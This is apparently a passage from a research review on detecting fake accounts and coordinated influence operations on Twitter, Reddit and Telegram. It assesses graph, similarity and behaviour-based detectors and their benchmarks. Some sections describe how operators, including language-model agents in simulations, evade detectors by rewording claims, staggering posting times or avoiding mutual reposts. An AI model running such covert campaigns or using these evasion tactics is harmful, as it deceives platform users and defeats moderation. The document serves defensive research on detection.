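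Yang and colleagues say that CIA found 20 times as many spammers as a random choice of 4,000 accounts. By their own figures, a random choice should contain about 16 spammers, which makes the ratio closer to 15, so their random sample probably had slightly fewer spammers than expected. CIA also found 2.6 times as many as a breadth-first search, which takes the accounts nearest to the seeds. Yang and colleagues did not run CIA without its wording weights, so it is unclear whether using behaviour found more spammers than links alone would have.

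CIA did better when it ran repeatedly. Yang and colleagues started from 50 seeds, and after each run they added only the spammers that CIA had correctly found to the seeds. After three rounds they had about 500 spammers, close to a quarter of the total. To do the same in practice, a person would have to check the suspects between rounds.

Starting from 100 known spammers, CIA found 245 others. It found only 6 when the seeds were 100 accounts that had posted malicious URLs but were not identified as spammers, and 2 when they were 100 ordinary accounts. Links among the spammers explain much of this difference. Nearly 88% of the follow links between spammers joined accounts that had spread the same malicious URL, so most of these follow links stayed within one campaign. A seed from one campaign is therefore useful for finding other accounts in that campaign, but probably less useful for finding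 accounts in others.

Other tests swapped the labels of a random share of the known accounts. On the Facebook network with few attack edges, SybilWalk's AUC stayed near 1 with up to 20% of the labels wrong. Wang and colleagues found that SybilSCAR could tolerate up to 40%, whereas SybilRank did worse than guessing once more than 20% were wrong. They suggest that each wrong label turns ordinary links into attack edges. If an investigator labels a genuine user as fake, that user's friendships count as links between a fake account and genuine ones, so methods that can handle many attack edges can also handle many wrong labels.

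These results are probably optimistic for a small investigation. The label errors fell on random accounts, and the tests had 100 or more labels of each kind, so correct labels surrounded the wrong ones. An analyst with four seeds who gets one wrong has an error rate of 25%. Real mistakes also tend to cluster, for example among sincere supporters of the cause the fakes promote, and clustered errors reinforce one another.

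### Adding attributes and activity

Suspicion scores seldom reach fake accounts that link only to genuine users, but account attributes can help to find them. SybilFuse, Gao and colleagues' system, trains a classifier on the attributes of some known accounts and uses its output as the starting score for every account. It then spreads these scores along the links by random walk or belief propagation. A second classifier can identify links that probably join a fake to a genuine user, so that those links carry less of the score.

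Gao and colleagues first simulated 1,000 genuine accounts and 500 fakes, with about ten links each inside their own group and two attack edges per fake. They gave the account classifier an error rate of 30% for both kinds. On its own, it would flag 350 fakes and 300 genuine users, a precision of 54%. After belief propagation, more than 98% of accounts had the right label. A typical fake has ten fake neighbours, about seven of them classified as fake, so combining the neighbours' classifications usually corrects an error on one account. In another simulation, SybilFuse had only one known fake, one known genuine account and a link classifier that was wrong 30% of the time, and it still classified more than 92% of accounts correctly. This is the best simulated evidence here that behaviour can guide scoring from very few seeds, but the classifier's errors were independent of the links.

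On real Twitter data, Gao and colleagues found no attributes that separated good links from bad ones, so they gave every link the same weight. Their tests on real accounts therefore covered only the starting scores. These scores were themselves computed from three attributes of the follow graph: the share of an account's followers whom it follows back, the share of the people it follows who follow it back, and how often its contacts are connected to each other.

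One test of SybilFuse started with 8,167 accounts from the data behind CIA, including 809 fakes with about 50 attack edges each. More than 98% of the 400 accounts that SybilFuse ranked as most suspicious were fakes. Averaged over lists of up to 500 accounts, the share of fakes was about 58 percentage points lower for the classifier alone and about 13 points lower for SybilSCAR, the best method using only links. A simple vote between the classifier and a link method also did worse than SybilFuse. The classifier, which used account attributes, and the link methods found different accounts. Three quarters of the fakes that the classifier found had no links to other fakes, while 62% to 72% of those found by four link methods belonged to the largest connected group of fakes.

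A larger test used 21.3 million accounts, of which Twitter had suspended 145,000, and kept only links between accounts that followed each other. SybilFuse scored 0.85 with belief propagation, compared with 0.74 for SybilSCAR. With a random walk it scored 0.81, barely better than CIA's 0.80. Gao and colleagues give no score for the classifier alone on this graph, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.85 came from the attributes.

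Activity data can also supplement friendship data, because people are choosier about whom they reply to or repost than about whom they befriend. *Enhancing Sybil Detection via Social-Activity Networks* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues) describes Sybil_SAN, which runs linked random walks over the friendship graph and a second graph of posts, mentions and reposts. Trust passes to accounts that trusted people mention or repost. In simulations with 300 attack edges per fake account, Sybil_SAN kept an AUC above 0.8, while SybilRank, SybilWalk and SybilSCAR fell below 0.4.

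Zhang and colleagues then tested Sybil_SAN on real Twitter data, with 409,694 genuine accounts and 40,548 fakes. SybilRank scored 0.52 on the friendship links alone. Giving more weight to links with more interaction lowered its score to 0.48, while deleting links without any interaction instead raised it to 0.62. Sybil_SAN scored 0.73. Activity therefore helped, except when the method used it only to reweight friendships. Zhang and colleagues explain that 28% of the users interacted with others at most once, so reweighting friendships by activity makes quiet people look like fakes.

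The simulations had also made the task too easy. They assumed that genuine users interact with fakes at a rate between 0.0001% and 0.1% of their interactions with one another, but in the real data the rate was at least 0.7%.

| Twitter test | Fakes | Attack edges per fake | Known fakes / known genuine | SybilRank | CIA | SybilWalk | SybilSCAR | Links with attributes or activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
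| Jia and colleagues, cleaned graph | 205,000 | 100 | 50,000 / 50,000 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues, same graph, uncleaned | 205,000 | 182 | about 2,500 / 2,500 | 0.37 | – | about 0.77 | 0.80 | – |
| Gao and colleagues | 145,000 | 127 | 3,000 / 3,000 | 0.57 | 0.80 | – | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 40,500 | 434 | 10 / 50 | 0.52 | – | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.73 |

The rows differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but SybilSCAR's AUC fell sharply, from 0.80 to 0.15. An AUC of 0.15 means that the method usually ranked real accounts as more suspicious than fake ones. The fakes in that test had the most attack edges, and the method had only 60 known accounts to start from. An investigator with only a few known accounts should expect results closer to the last row than to the first. Combining sources gave the best score in both tests where it was tried, beating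 the best alternative by 5 and 11 points.

### Graph neural networks and the TwiBot benchmarks

Newer detectors learn from labelled examples how to combine links and behaviour. In a graph neural network, each account starts with a list of numbers that describe its profile and posts. Each layer averages the lists of an account's neighbours and mixes the result with the account's own list, using learned weights. After two layers, the list reflects all accounts within two links, and a classifier uses it to predict whether the account is fake.

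Averaging over neighbours works poorly when fakes have many genuine contacts. If nine of a fake's ten neighbours are genuine, the average mostly describes genuine users and can hide what is odd about the fake itself. The SAHG detector (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps an account's own attributes separate from those of its neighbourhood until the final classification.

Such detectors are usually tested on TwiBot-20, which has about 230,000 Twitter users, and TwiBot-22, which has a million. According to *MAG-Bot* (2026), many previously strong methods did worse on TwiBot-20 because its conditions were more realistic, and BotRGCN, an early graph neural network that handles each kind of link separately, could detect disguised bots. Both benchmarks are still in use, but the leading methods have changed. *HW-GNN* (2025) uses BotRGCN as a baseline, and Katyal's *Account-History Features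 for Social Bot Detection* (2026) names BotBR, a 2025 system that balances several kinds of attributes with graph learning, as state of the art on TwiBot-22. Scores from before 2025 are therefore mostly of historical interest. HCGBot (2026) builds a graph of implicit interactions that follow links do not show, according to *Improving Fake Profile Detection Through Multimodal Learning and Research-Guided Feature Integration* (2026).

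Good results on these benchmarks are weaker evidence than they seem that a detector can find covert networks. TwiBot labels each account as a bot or a human, not as a member of a group, so a detector can do well without recovering any network. Accounts in an operation staffed by people would count as human.

There is also little evidence about whether links help detect bots that run on language models. SAHG had the highest accuracy and F1 on three benchmarks, but the two that cover such bots, Fox8-23 and BotSim-24, contain no real social links. On those two, Lu and colleagues gave every graph method a similarity network instead, which joins accounts with similar attributes, so the results cannot show that follows or replies help. The third benchmark, MGTAB, has seven kinds of real relation but only 10,199 accounts.

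Classifiers can score highly using account attributes alone. Katyal trained them on 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots, and reached an AUC of 0.977 with account history (such as age, follower counts and profile completeness), 0.830 with text and 0.981 with both. However, 46% of the humans had a verified badge, against 1% of the bots, and a typical human had nearly 10,000 followers. The classifiers may have learned mainly to tell prominent people from obscure accounts, which would be little help in separating fakes from ordinary users.

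Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, found this problem throughout the field. They trained very small decision trees on the standard Twitter datasets, including TwiBot-20, and on most of them came close to the best published results. On one popular dataset, a single yes-or-no question separated bots from humans with 98% accuracy. One question that works there is whether an account has tweeted the word "earthquake". All of the genuine accounts had, because researchers had collected them for a project on natural disasters. Models trained on one dataset did poorly on others, and training on all but one dataset and testing on the one left out did not fix this. Accuracy on a held-out part of the same dataset is therefore weak evidence of how a detector would do on a new operation.

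### Labels from older detectors

In every large Twitter test above, the accounts labelled fake are those that Twitter suspended. Each new method's score therefore partly measures how closely its results match those of Twitter's own detector.

Testing a detector on accounts that Twitter suspended can be circular, as SybilFuse shows. Yang and colleagues cite a Twitter rule under which an account could be suspended if it followed many people but had few followers. One of SybilFuse's three attributes is the share of the people an account follows who follow it back, which is usually low for such accounts. The classifier may therefore have partly learned Twitter's rule. The links could be circular too, because if Twitter's staff investigated the contacts of each fake they found, the suspended accounts would be more closely linked to one another than the fakes they missed.

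*A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) reports that the labels in TwiBot-22 come from eight hand-written rules and seven older classifiers, which a program called Snorkel merges into one label per account. *TwiBot-22* (2022) adds that 1,000 expert annotations guided the merging. Its experts agreed with these labels more often than with the crowdsourced ones in TwiBot-20, so the merged labels are an improvement. But a detector would usually lose points for finding a kind of bot that all the older classifiers miss.

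Twitter's suspensions also miss some fake accounts, so using them as the test understates a method's precision. Gao and colleagues checked by hand the 100 accounts that SybilFuse ranked as most suspicious on the large graph. Twitter had suspended 71 of them, which gave a measured precision of 71%. Of the other 29, 24 were clearly fake, three were genuine, and two had hidden their posts, so the true precision was at least 95%. Some of the 470,000 accounts that SybilWalk seemed to flag wrongly must also be fake, although accounts lower down the list are much less likely to be fake than the top 100.

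Other errors work in the opposite direction. Twitter suspended some real people for abuse or other offences, and the tests count it as a success when a detector flags them. The tests also leave out deleted accounts, of which Wang and colleagues counted 5.3 million, 26 times the number of suspended ones. Accounts that an operator deletes after use would be missing from the data.

Inspectors could estimate SybilWalk's precision to within about five percentage points by manually checking a random sample of 400 of the roughly 600,000 accounts it flagged. But Hays and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to take an account for a bot when they disagree with its opinions. This bias would matter most in judging a political influence operation.

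## Experiments on recorded and simulated influence operations

Twitter and Reddit have published lists of accounts that they attribute to state-backed influence operations. Neither platform explains how it found the accounts, but the lists show which operation each one belonged to, which ordinary suspensions do not. Researchers can therefore hide some of an operation's accounts and check whether a method finds them. Many of these tests use similarity networks, because accounts in the same operation may have few links to one another.

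### Building a similarity network

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui et al., 2020) describes a general method for finding coordinated accounts. It assumes that genuine users act more or less independently, so a surprising overlap between two accounts suggests coordination.

1. The analyst guesses what the operator's accounts do in common, such as sharing the same links, and collects every instance.
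2. A two-sided graph joins each account to each thing it shared. Repeated sharing adds weight, and things that very many accounts shared lose weight.
3. The analyst compares every pair of accounts and joins them with an edge whose weight is their similarity. This step is a projection, because the shared things drop out and only accounts remain.
4. The analyst deletes weak edges and treats each group of accounts that is still connected as a possible cluster.

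In the second step, the usual weight of a link for an account is

times the account shared it × log(number of accounts ÷ number of accounts that shared it)

The usual measure of similarity between two accounts is the cosine. It multiplies their weights for each thing, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Accounts with identical lists score 1, and accounts with nothing in common score 0.

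Suppose A, B and C are among 1,000 accounts, and all three shared a news story that 500 accounts shared. A and B also shared a page that only four accounts shared, and C shared a different page that only four accounts shared. The news story has a weight of log(1,000 ÷ 500), or 0.69, and each page has a weight of log(1,000 ÷ 4), or 5.5. The similarity of A and B is 1. The similarity of A and C is 0.69² ÷ (0.69² + 5.5²), or about 0.016. With equal weights, the similarity of A and C would be 0.5.

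The analyst's initial guess about which behaviour is suspicious determines what the network can reveal. Pacheco and colleagues looked for Twitter accounts that had used the same handle (the name after the @ sign) at different times. They found 7,879, including a group of 722 that shared 181 handles. Ordinary users rarely swap handles, so every edge in that network was suspicious. Shared images and links are much weaker evidence, since fans and activists share them too. For these, Pacheco and colleagues keep only the strongest edges. They also recommend that a person inspect the clusters, because coordinated accounts may be neither automated nor malicious.

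The recipe uses no seeds, but an investigator who knows a few members could start random walks from them on the resulting graph. Computing every edge can be slow, because one link with 10,000 sharers creates about 50 million pairs, but the walk doesn't need the projection. The walker can step from an account to something it shared, and then to one of the accounts that shared it. From A, it goes to the news story half the time, so it reaches each of the story's 500 sharers with probability 0.001. It goes to the obscure page the other half of the time, so it reaches each of that page's four sharers with probability 0.125. B, which shared both, receives 0.126, and C, which shared only the story, receives 0.001, so popular items count for little even without special weights.

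### Similarity networks on operations from six country groups

Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, tested similarity networks on Twitter's archive. They compared 9,663 accounts that Twitter had named as part of influence operations with about 159,000 ordinary users who discussed the same topics at the same time. They built one network for each of five behaviours: reposting the same posts, sharing the same links, using the same hashtags in the same order, reposting the same users within seconds, and writing similar text. A sixth network combined these, joining two accounts if any of the five did.

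| Operation | Named accounts | Ordinary users | Named accounts in the best single network | Named accounts in the fused network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5,191 | 76,286 | 77% (links) | 84% |
| Russia | 3,487 | 31,317 | 94% (links) | 97% |
| Cuba | 503 | 30,099 | 94% (reposts) | 97% |
| Egypt and UAE | 240 | 370 | 89% (links) | 96% |
| Iran | 209 | 16,885 | 64% (text) | 87% |
| Venezuela | 33 | 3,865 | 91% (links) | 96% |

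The last column limits the recall of any method that spreads a score over these networks, because no score can reach an account without edges. The best single behaviour differed between operations. Shared links covered 94% of the Russian accounts but only 44% of the Cuban ones, so an investigator who picks the wrong behaviour could miss most of a network.

Deleting weak edges worked poorly. With the thresholds of earlier studies, the average AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.61 depending on the behaviour, and tuning the thresholds on the labels raised this range only to 0.52 to 0.72. Luceri and colleagues got better results when they ranked accounts by eigenvector centrality, which gives an account a high score if its neighbours have high scores. This raised precision by 0.42 on average, with similar recall. On the fused network it gave an average AUC of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.76. Members of an operation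 usually resemble many other accounts, often only slightly, and centrality adds up these weak resemblances.

Part of this success may come from differences in how much the accounts posted. The archive holds the full history of each named account, but the comparison data has at most 100 posts per ordinary user for each operation. The Chinese accounts average about 2,700 posts each and their comparison group about 46. An account with more posts has more chances to match another account, and the best version of the method counted only whether an edge existed, not its weight. Luceri and colleagues acknowledge that such differences could separate the two groups regardless of coordination.

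Centrality is also only useful if the operation is the most tightly connected group in the data. Suppose 100 fakes all resemble one another, 200 fans of a singer do the same, and no edge joins the two groups. Eigenvector centrality gives the fans all the score and the fakes none, because each fan is connected to more accounts. Suspicion spread from one known fake would stay among the fakes, so seeds could help on a platform with many fan groups. Analysts still use centrality without seeds. For example, *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior* (2026) uses it to rank accounts in a network of shared reposts.

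Luceri and colleagues came closer to using seeds when they trained a classifier on labelled accounts. They used node2vec, which took 16 random walks of 16 steps from each account in the fused network and gave similar lists of numbers to accounts that appeared on the same walks. The classifier learned from these lists and reached an average F1 of 0.82 and a precision of 0.96. Random walks over a similarity network can therefore carry information from known accounts to unknown ones. However, the classifier was trained on nine tenths of the labels, and an analyst who has just found a network may know only four of its accounts.

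### The nearest test of seeds with behaviour

No published experiment appears to have run attribute-weighted diffusion from seed accounts, such as the methods of Yang and Fountoulakis or of Back de Luca and colleagues, on a labelled influence operation. The nearest test is *TROLLMAGNIFIER* (Saeed, Ali and colleagues, 2021), which starts from known troll accounts and looks for others that behave similarly towards them. Troll accounts here are fake accounts that people run by hand for an operation.

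TrollMagnifier started from 335 seed accounts that Reddit had linked to a Russian operation between 2015 and 2018. It first collected every account that had commented on a seed's post or had posted something under the same title as a seed, which gave 53,763 candidates. A classifier then flagged 1,248 of these using nine features, six of which compare the candidate with the seeds, such as the share of its comments that reply to a seed. The search for candidates resembles one step of a walk from the seeds, and the classifier then filters the result by behaviour. No score spreads further, so the method cannot find a fake account two steps away from every seed.

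In cross-validation on 335 trolls and 335 other candidates, the classifier reached an F1 of 97.8%, which implies an error rate of about 2.2%. If it wrongly flagged 2.2% of the genuine candidates, it would produce nearly 1,200 false alarms, almost as many accounts as it flagged in total. The list of flagged accounts could therefore contain few trolls despite the high cross-validation score.

Saeed and colleagues found that 66% of the flagged accounts showed at least one suspicious sign. For example, 298 no longer existed or were suspended, 304 had deleted some of their posts, and 66 were created on the same day as a known troll account. Some of these signs are weak evidence without a comparison group, since ordinary people delete posts too. Timing is better evidence, because the daily number of posts by flagged accounts had a correlation of 0.5 with that of the seeds, compared with 0.07 for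 unflagged candidates. The correlation hardly changed for the 424 flagged accounts that showed none of the signs. The list therefore probably contains many real trolls, but the test cannot show how many.

Recall is even less certain. Two people read the posts of 20 unflagged candidates, and one of them judged two to be trolls. Saeed and colleagues conclude that the false negative rate is at most about 10%. But if 10% of the 52,515 unflagged candidates were trolls, the method would have missed about 5,250, more than four times the number of accounts it flagged, and recall would be below 20%. A sample of 20 is too small to show whether recall is high or low.

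In the same data, the operation had few direct links. The 335 trolls wrote about 21 comments each, roughly 7,000 in all. About 170 of these were direct replies to one another's posts and 49 were replies to one another's comments, so only about 3% stayed inside the group. The inside-to-outside ratio r is then about 0.03, and lower still if comments from other people to trolls are counted. A walk over replies would leave such a group almost at once. Shared titles, a similarity signal, separated trolls from random users much more clearly than replies did. AI-run networks may be easier to find through direct links. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) describes 1,140 Twitter accounts, apparently running on ChatGPT, that densely followed one another.

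### What graph features added in ALETHEIA

Saeed later studied the same Russian accounts again, using a graph neural network, in *ALETHEIA* (Saeed, King and Huang, 2025). The graph contains about 46,000 Reddit accounts, 288 of them trolls, with edges for replies and for posts with the same title. The network's inputs for each account are simple link statistics, such as its number of links and the average number of links its neighbours have, and optionally a numerical summary of its posts. Training used 80% of the accounts and testing used the other 20%, with tenfold cross-validation.

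ALETHEIA's reported F1 on Reddit was 96.4%, against 92.7% for TrollMagnifier's features. The reported recall and AUC are almost identical for every method, which suggests that both are averages of the results for trolls and for genuine users. Since nearly all genuine users are easy to classify, the average is higher than the result for trolls alone. The table gives estimates for trolls alone, based on the reported averages and the 288 trolls.

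| Method | Reported F1 | Estimated share of trolls found | Estimated precision for trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 58.6% | 1% | 39% |
| Plain PageRank, no seeds | 62.4% | 88% | 2% |
| TrollMagnifier's features | 92.7% | 81% | 91% |
| ALETHEIA, graph features | 94.4% | 84% | 94% |
| ALETHEIA, graph features and text | 96.4% | 87% | 99% |

On these estimates, the F1 for trolls alone rose from about 85% to 89% with graph features, and to 93% when text was added. Text was nearly useless by itself but improved the graph method, much as the theory of combined sources predicts. PageRank did badly because it ranks accounts by importance, and many genuine users are important.

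The average F1 on five operations from X was even higher, at about 98%, but those graphs have a serious flaw. The archive contains only posts by trolls, so every edge records a troll's action, and genuine users appear only where a troll replied to or reposted them. Checking whether an account ever acted in the data would therefore separate the two groups almost perfectly, which could explain the high score. Two other results fit this explanation. Plain PageRank scored between 90% and 96% on these graphs, compared with 62% on Reddit, and the numbers of links were the most useful features. The Reddit result is much better evidence for graph features, which helped modestly there.

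### Behaviour without links

Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026), in *Beyond Content*, tested whether behaviour alone could identify 99 accounts from the same Russian operation among 11,965 ordinary Reddit users. They ignored who replied to whom. For each user, they recorded a sequence of situations, such as having just received a reply that disagrees, and actions, such as starting a thread, commenting directly on a post, replying to a comment or waiting. The 12 situations and six actions give 72 probabilities that describe each user's habits. The method uses a little text, because a language model judges whether each reply agrees or disagrees.

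A classifier trained on these habits had a median F1 of 94.9%, averaged over both classes, compared with 91.2% for one trained on the text of the posts. After only three actions, the habit classifier still scored 91.4%, while the text classifier scored 74.2%. Half of the trolls mostly started new threads, about a third mostly commented directly on posts, and few replied to other people's comments. Trolls also posted in bursts, posting again within a minute 25% of the time, twice as often as ordinary users.

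The test used equal numbers of trolls and ordinary users, matched by the length of their histories. If the classifier is wrong about 5% of the time for both groups, it would flag 94 of the 99 trolls and about 600 of the 11,965 ordinary users, a precision of about 13%. Such a classifier is most useful when combined with links. With 95% accuracy and r at 0.5, the formula for diffusion with a classifier's labels gives an F1 of about 0.88. With r at 0.03, as in the comments of the Russian accounts, it gives only 0.24, which is still optimistic because the formula assumes a dense group. An investigator using this classifier should therefore spread suspicion over a network with a much higher r, such as one based on shared titles or links.

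The classifier consistently missed three trolls. They mostly replied to other people, as ordinary users do, and Schneider and colleagues found no clear signs of propaganda in their posts. Reddit may have labelled them wrongly, or the operation may have used them as cover.

### Operations the detector has not seen

ALETHEIA and the classifier by Schneider and colleagues were both tested on accounts from the same operation as their training accounts, so the tests show only whether a detector can find the rest of a partly known operation. The habits of the Russian accounts give reason to doubt that the detectors would also find an unknown one. An operator who prefers replying to starting threads would look like the three accounts that the classifier missed, and language models make replies easy to produce.

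Pacheco and colleagues' method and Luceri and colleagues' centrality ranking need no training, and both can find a new operation if it shows one of the behaviours the analyst chose to look for. TrollMagnifier needs seed accounts from the new operation. Luceri and colleagues also trained their classifier on accounts active up to a certain year and tested it on accounts that became active later. By 2017 its precision was nearly perfect and its F1 was above 0.70, but the later accounts could belong to the same operations as the earlier ones.

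*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns* (2026) argues that detectors trained on labelled operations cannot detect new ones at all, and proposes looking for unusual accounts instead. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) also works without labels, inferring which accounts contribute to a campaign and which narratives they push. The first paper's claim about trained detectors is justified for text but too strong for networks. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) compares several detectors on an actor that none of them had trained on, using a score where about 0.5 is no better than chance.

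| Detector | Evidence it uses | Familiar data | New actor | New actor, later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | text | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Recurrent network | how posts spread | 0.86 | 0.57 | – |
| MetaTroll | individual accounts, with adjustments for each campaign | – | 0.65 | – |
| Fused network | similar behaviour | – | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| IOHunter | network and text | – | 0.79 | 0.72 |

The text detector had the best score on familiar data and the worst on the new actor. A new operation covers a new subject in different words, but it still has to repeat its messages through many accounts. IOHunter, which combines a network with text, did better than either the network or the text detector. This is the best evidence from recorded operations that links and behaviour together help to find a group that is new to the detector, although the systems also differ in other ways. Scores of 0.7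 to 0.8 are still far below the 95% or more that the same kinds of detector reach within one operation.

### Do language-model agents leave links?

Most accounts in the recorded operations belonged to people, some of whom used simple automation. To see how language-model agents would coordinate, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a small platform with 50 agents. Ten were operators told to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 were ordinary users, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. The researchers ran three 50-round simulations for each of three briefings.

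| What the operators knew | Reposts aimed at other operators | Comments aimed at other operators | Similarity of the posts they reposted |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the goal | 82% | 48% | 0.28 |
| the goal and who their teammates were | 96% | 63% | 0.31 |
| the same, with joint planning every five rounds | 94% | 65% | 0.35 |

Operators aimed 82% of their reposts at other operators even without knowing who their teammates were, presumably because they were promoting the same candidate and hashtag. Picking agents at random would have given 18%. Telling operators their teammates' names had almost the same effect as letting them plan together. The similarity of their reposts was also much higher than that of ordinary users, at 0.11. Coordination can therefore appear in the data without being scripted.

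For reposts, r was between about 5 and 24, compared with 0.03 for the Russian accounts' comments on Reddit, so a walk along reposts from one known operator would easily find the others. Follows were less useful, since only 27% to 35% of the operators' follows went to one another. Orlando and colleagues measured coordination but did not run a detector, and the agents faced no detection or moderation. The operators also made up a fifth of the platform. The high r shows how agents behave when they have no need to hide, and whoever runs them could tell them not to repost one another.

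### Which signals survive rewording

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested detectors on simulated campaigns on Telegram, where channels broadcast to subscribers. They took a million real messages from 195 public channels about the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran, and added posts that a language model wrote for groups of 5, 10 or 20 invented channels. Each invented channel imitated the style of a real one, posted ten ordinary messages a day as cover, and pushed a fictional claim once or four times a day.

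The campaigns differed in whether the channels copied the claim, reworded it, translated it or restated it in their own style, and in whether they posted it within five minutes of each other or over six hours. Five detectors looked for pairs of channels with matching posts. For each pair, Antonakaki and Ioannidis divided the number of matches by the square root of the product of the two channels' post counts. A channel's score was the sum of its five highest pair values. This is a similarity network with channels in place of accounts. The table gives the AUC for each detector.

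| Signal | Campaigns that leave the signal | Campaigns that vary it |
|---|---|---|
| identical text | perfect for copied posts | 0.36–0.53 for reworded posts |
| same link | perfect when posts carry a link | uninformative without one |
| same posting times | 0.95–0.97 within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 over six hours |
| similar words | – | 0.86–0.93 for reworded claims with invented names, 0.74–0.80 for vague claims |
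| similar meaning | 1.00 at four posts a day, even if reworded or translated | 0.94 and 0.87 for vague claims once a day |

Only similarity of meaning still worked after rewording, translation and staggered timing, and it failed when the channels posted less often. With one vague claim a day in each channel's own style, the AUC was still 0.87, but the ten most suspicious channels contained, on average, fewer than one campaign channel. To catch 80% of the campaign, an analyst would also have to flag about 17% of the real channels, or about 32 real channels for eight campaign channels.

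Arithmetic explains most of this. Suppose each claim matches once between every pair of campaign channels. At four claims and ten cover posts a day, a pair scores 4/14, and five pairs total about 1.4. At one claim a day and the same ten cover posts, the total falls to 5/11 (0.45). A tenth of the real channels score above 0.44 on ordinary news, so the score does not separate the quieter campaign from them. Most of these channels are aggregators and state-aligned outlets that repeat the same sources, and they resemble one another more than they resemble the campaign.

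A seed might help here, as it does with fans of a singer, because an analyst who knows one campaign channel can rank other channels by similarity to it and ignore how closely the aggregators resemble one another. Antonakaki and Ioannidis did not test this. The cover posts could still make the ranking unreliable, because the model wrote them from the same headlines that the aggregators repeat.

### When the ordinary users are simulated too

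Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a full simulation, in which a language model imitated 100 ordinary channels using their real posting histories. They again added campaign channels, and every detector failed. Similarity of meaning, which had found the reworded campaign perfectly in the real data, had an AUC of about 0.6.

The campaign channels posted more cover material in the simulation, which diluted the signal, but the main cause was that ordinary channels also had high similarity scores. The typical ordinary channel scored 6.1 in the simulation and 0.14 in the real data. All the simulated channels used the same model and reacted to the same headlines, so even the ordinary ones looked like a coordinated campaign. This matters for any benchmark that simulates genuine users, and it could become a problem on real platforms if many genuine users write with the same few models.

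In the simulation, when some ordinary channels could read the campaign, 10 to 15 of them repeated its claims in their own words within a day, and the detector flagged many of them as members. Methods that spread suspicion from seeds through similar content would have the same problem, because content similarity alone cannot distinguish an operation's members from the people it has persuaded. The direction of influence could help, since persuaded channels repeat a claim after the campaign has posted it.

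Antonakaki and Ioannidis report that detectors trained on older datasets lost accuracy on BotSim, an earlier simulation of a network of bots that run on language models. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) similarly uses four simulated networks, including BotSim, to test detectors trained on TwiBot-22. One of these networks, OASIS, has 1,000 agents that interact for 50 rounds but no humans, so the researchers added 1,000 human accounts. Such mixtures can make the task too easy, as Hays and colleagues found with the standard Twitter datasets. BotSim's dataset also contains no real social links, as Lu and colleagues noted in their comparison, so it can test detection from profiles and text but not methods that spread suspicion along links.

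Simulations let researchers change one thing at a time while knowing every member of the campaign. TeleTwin shows that rewording defeats a search for identical text, and this holds however real operators behave. But no simulation can show how often real operators reword, stagger or slow their posts. The invented channels in TeleTwin had only two weeks of history, followed a fixed schedule and never reacted to being caught. Real operators may buy old accounts, build an audience for months, or mix people with software. The agents in these experiments also follow instructions, so a study that tells them to promote a hashtag measures the effect of that goal more than the habits of real operators.

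## Observation: what happened on real platforms

A platform that runs a detector on its live network has no labels to check the results against, so it pays people to inspect the flagged accounts. A few platforms have published the results of these inspections. Most of the accounts belonged to spammers or sellers of fake engagement, and the measurements date from before operators had capable language models. Even so, these measurements are still the best record of how graph methods work on a whole network.

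### SybilRank at Tuenti

In August 2011, the Spanish network Tuenti had about 11.3 million accounts and 1.4 billion friendships. Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank, their trust-spreading system, on all but the 75,000 or so accounts that had no path of friendships to the rest.

They spread the trust seeds over the network's communities, which they found with the Louvain method, a fast algorithm that repeatedly merges groups of well-linked accounts. It found 595 communities, 25 of them with more than 100,000 members. Staff inspected four accounts in each community and used those that looked genuine as seeds. That would be 2,380 accounts, but elsewhere the paper says about 100 were inspected, which would fit four in each of the 25 large communities. Even 2,380 accounts would take one reviewer only about a day.

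Before the run, Cao and colleagues also removed links from accounts with extremely many friends, because some of these were well-maintained fakes that could have added many attack edges. They set aside very new accounts too, since genuine newcomers have few friends and would have looked fake.

Reviewers then checked the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts, and all were fake. They next sampled 100 accounts from each block of 50,000 among the lowest million. Every sampled account in the lowest block was fake, as were about 90% of those sampled from the lowest 200,000. Above that, the share of fakes fell abruptly to about 50% and then to about 10%.

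About 20,000 of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts belonged to real people, so reviewers still had to check each one. At 350 checks an hour, the fastest rate that Tuenti gives, checking all 200,000 accounts and finding the 180,000 fakes would take about 570 hours. Finding the same number through user reports, where only 5% of the inspected accounts are fake, would take about 10,300 hours, or 18 times as long. A slower rate would not change that ratio. The comparison may favour SybilRank a little, because users report accounts that have bothered somebody, whereas the snapshot included dormant accounts that were perhaps doing no harm.

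The share of fakes fell higher up the ranking because SybilRank gives a lot of trust to fakes with many real friends. It mostly caught mass-produced accounts. Of the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts, 80% had at most ten friends, and many belonged to three large groups with a simple, tree-like pattern of links.

Cao and colleagues also tested the assumption that fakes are poorly connected to everyone else. In each of the 25 large communities, they measured how many steps a random walk takes before its starting point has little effect on where it is. Walks from random users mostly needed fewer than 100 steps, while walks from confirmed fakes needed many more. But SybilRank had caught those fakes, so the test could not show how well connected other fakes were.

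### RenRen: fakes that rarely befriend one another

RenRen was then the largest social network in China, with 120 million users. Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, studied 667,723 fake accounts that it had banned by February 2011. Only about 20% of them were friends with another fake. (The paper's introduction gives the isolated share as over 70%, and its main text gives 80%.)

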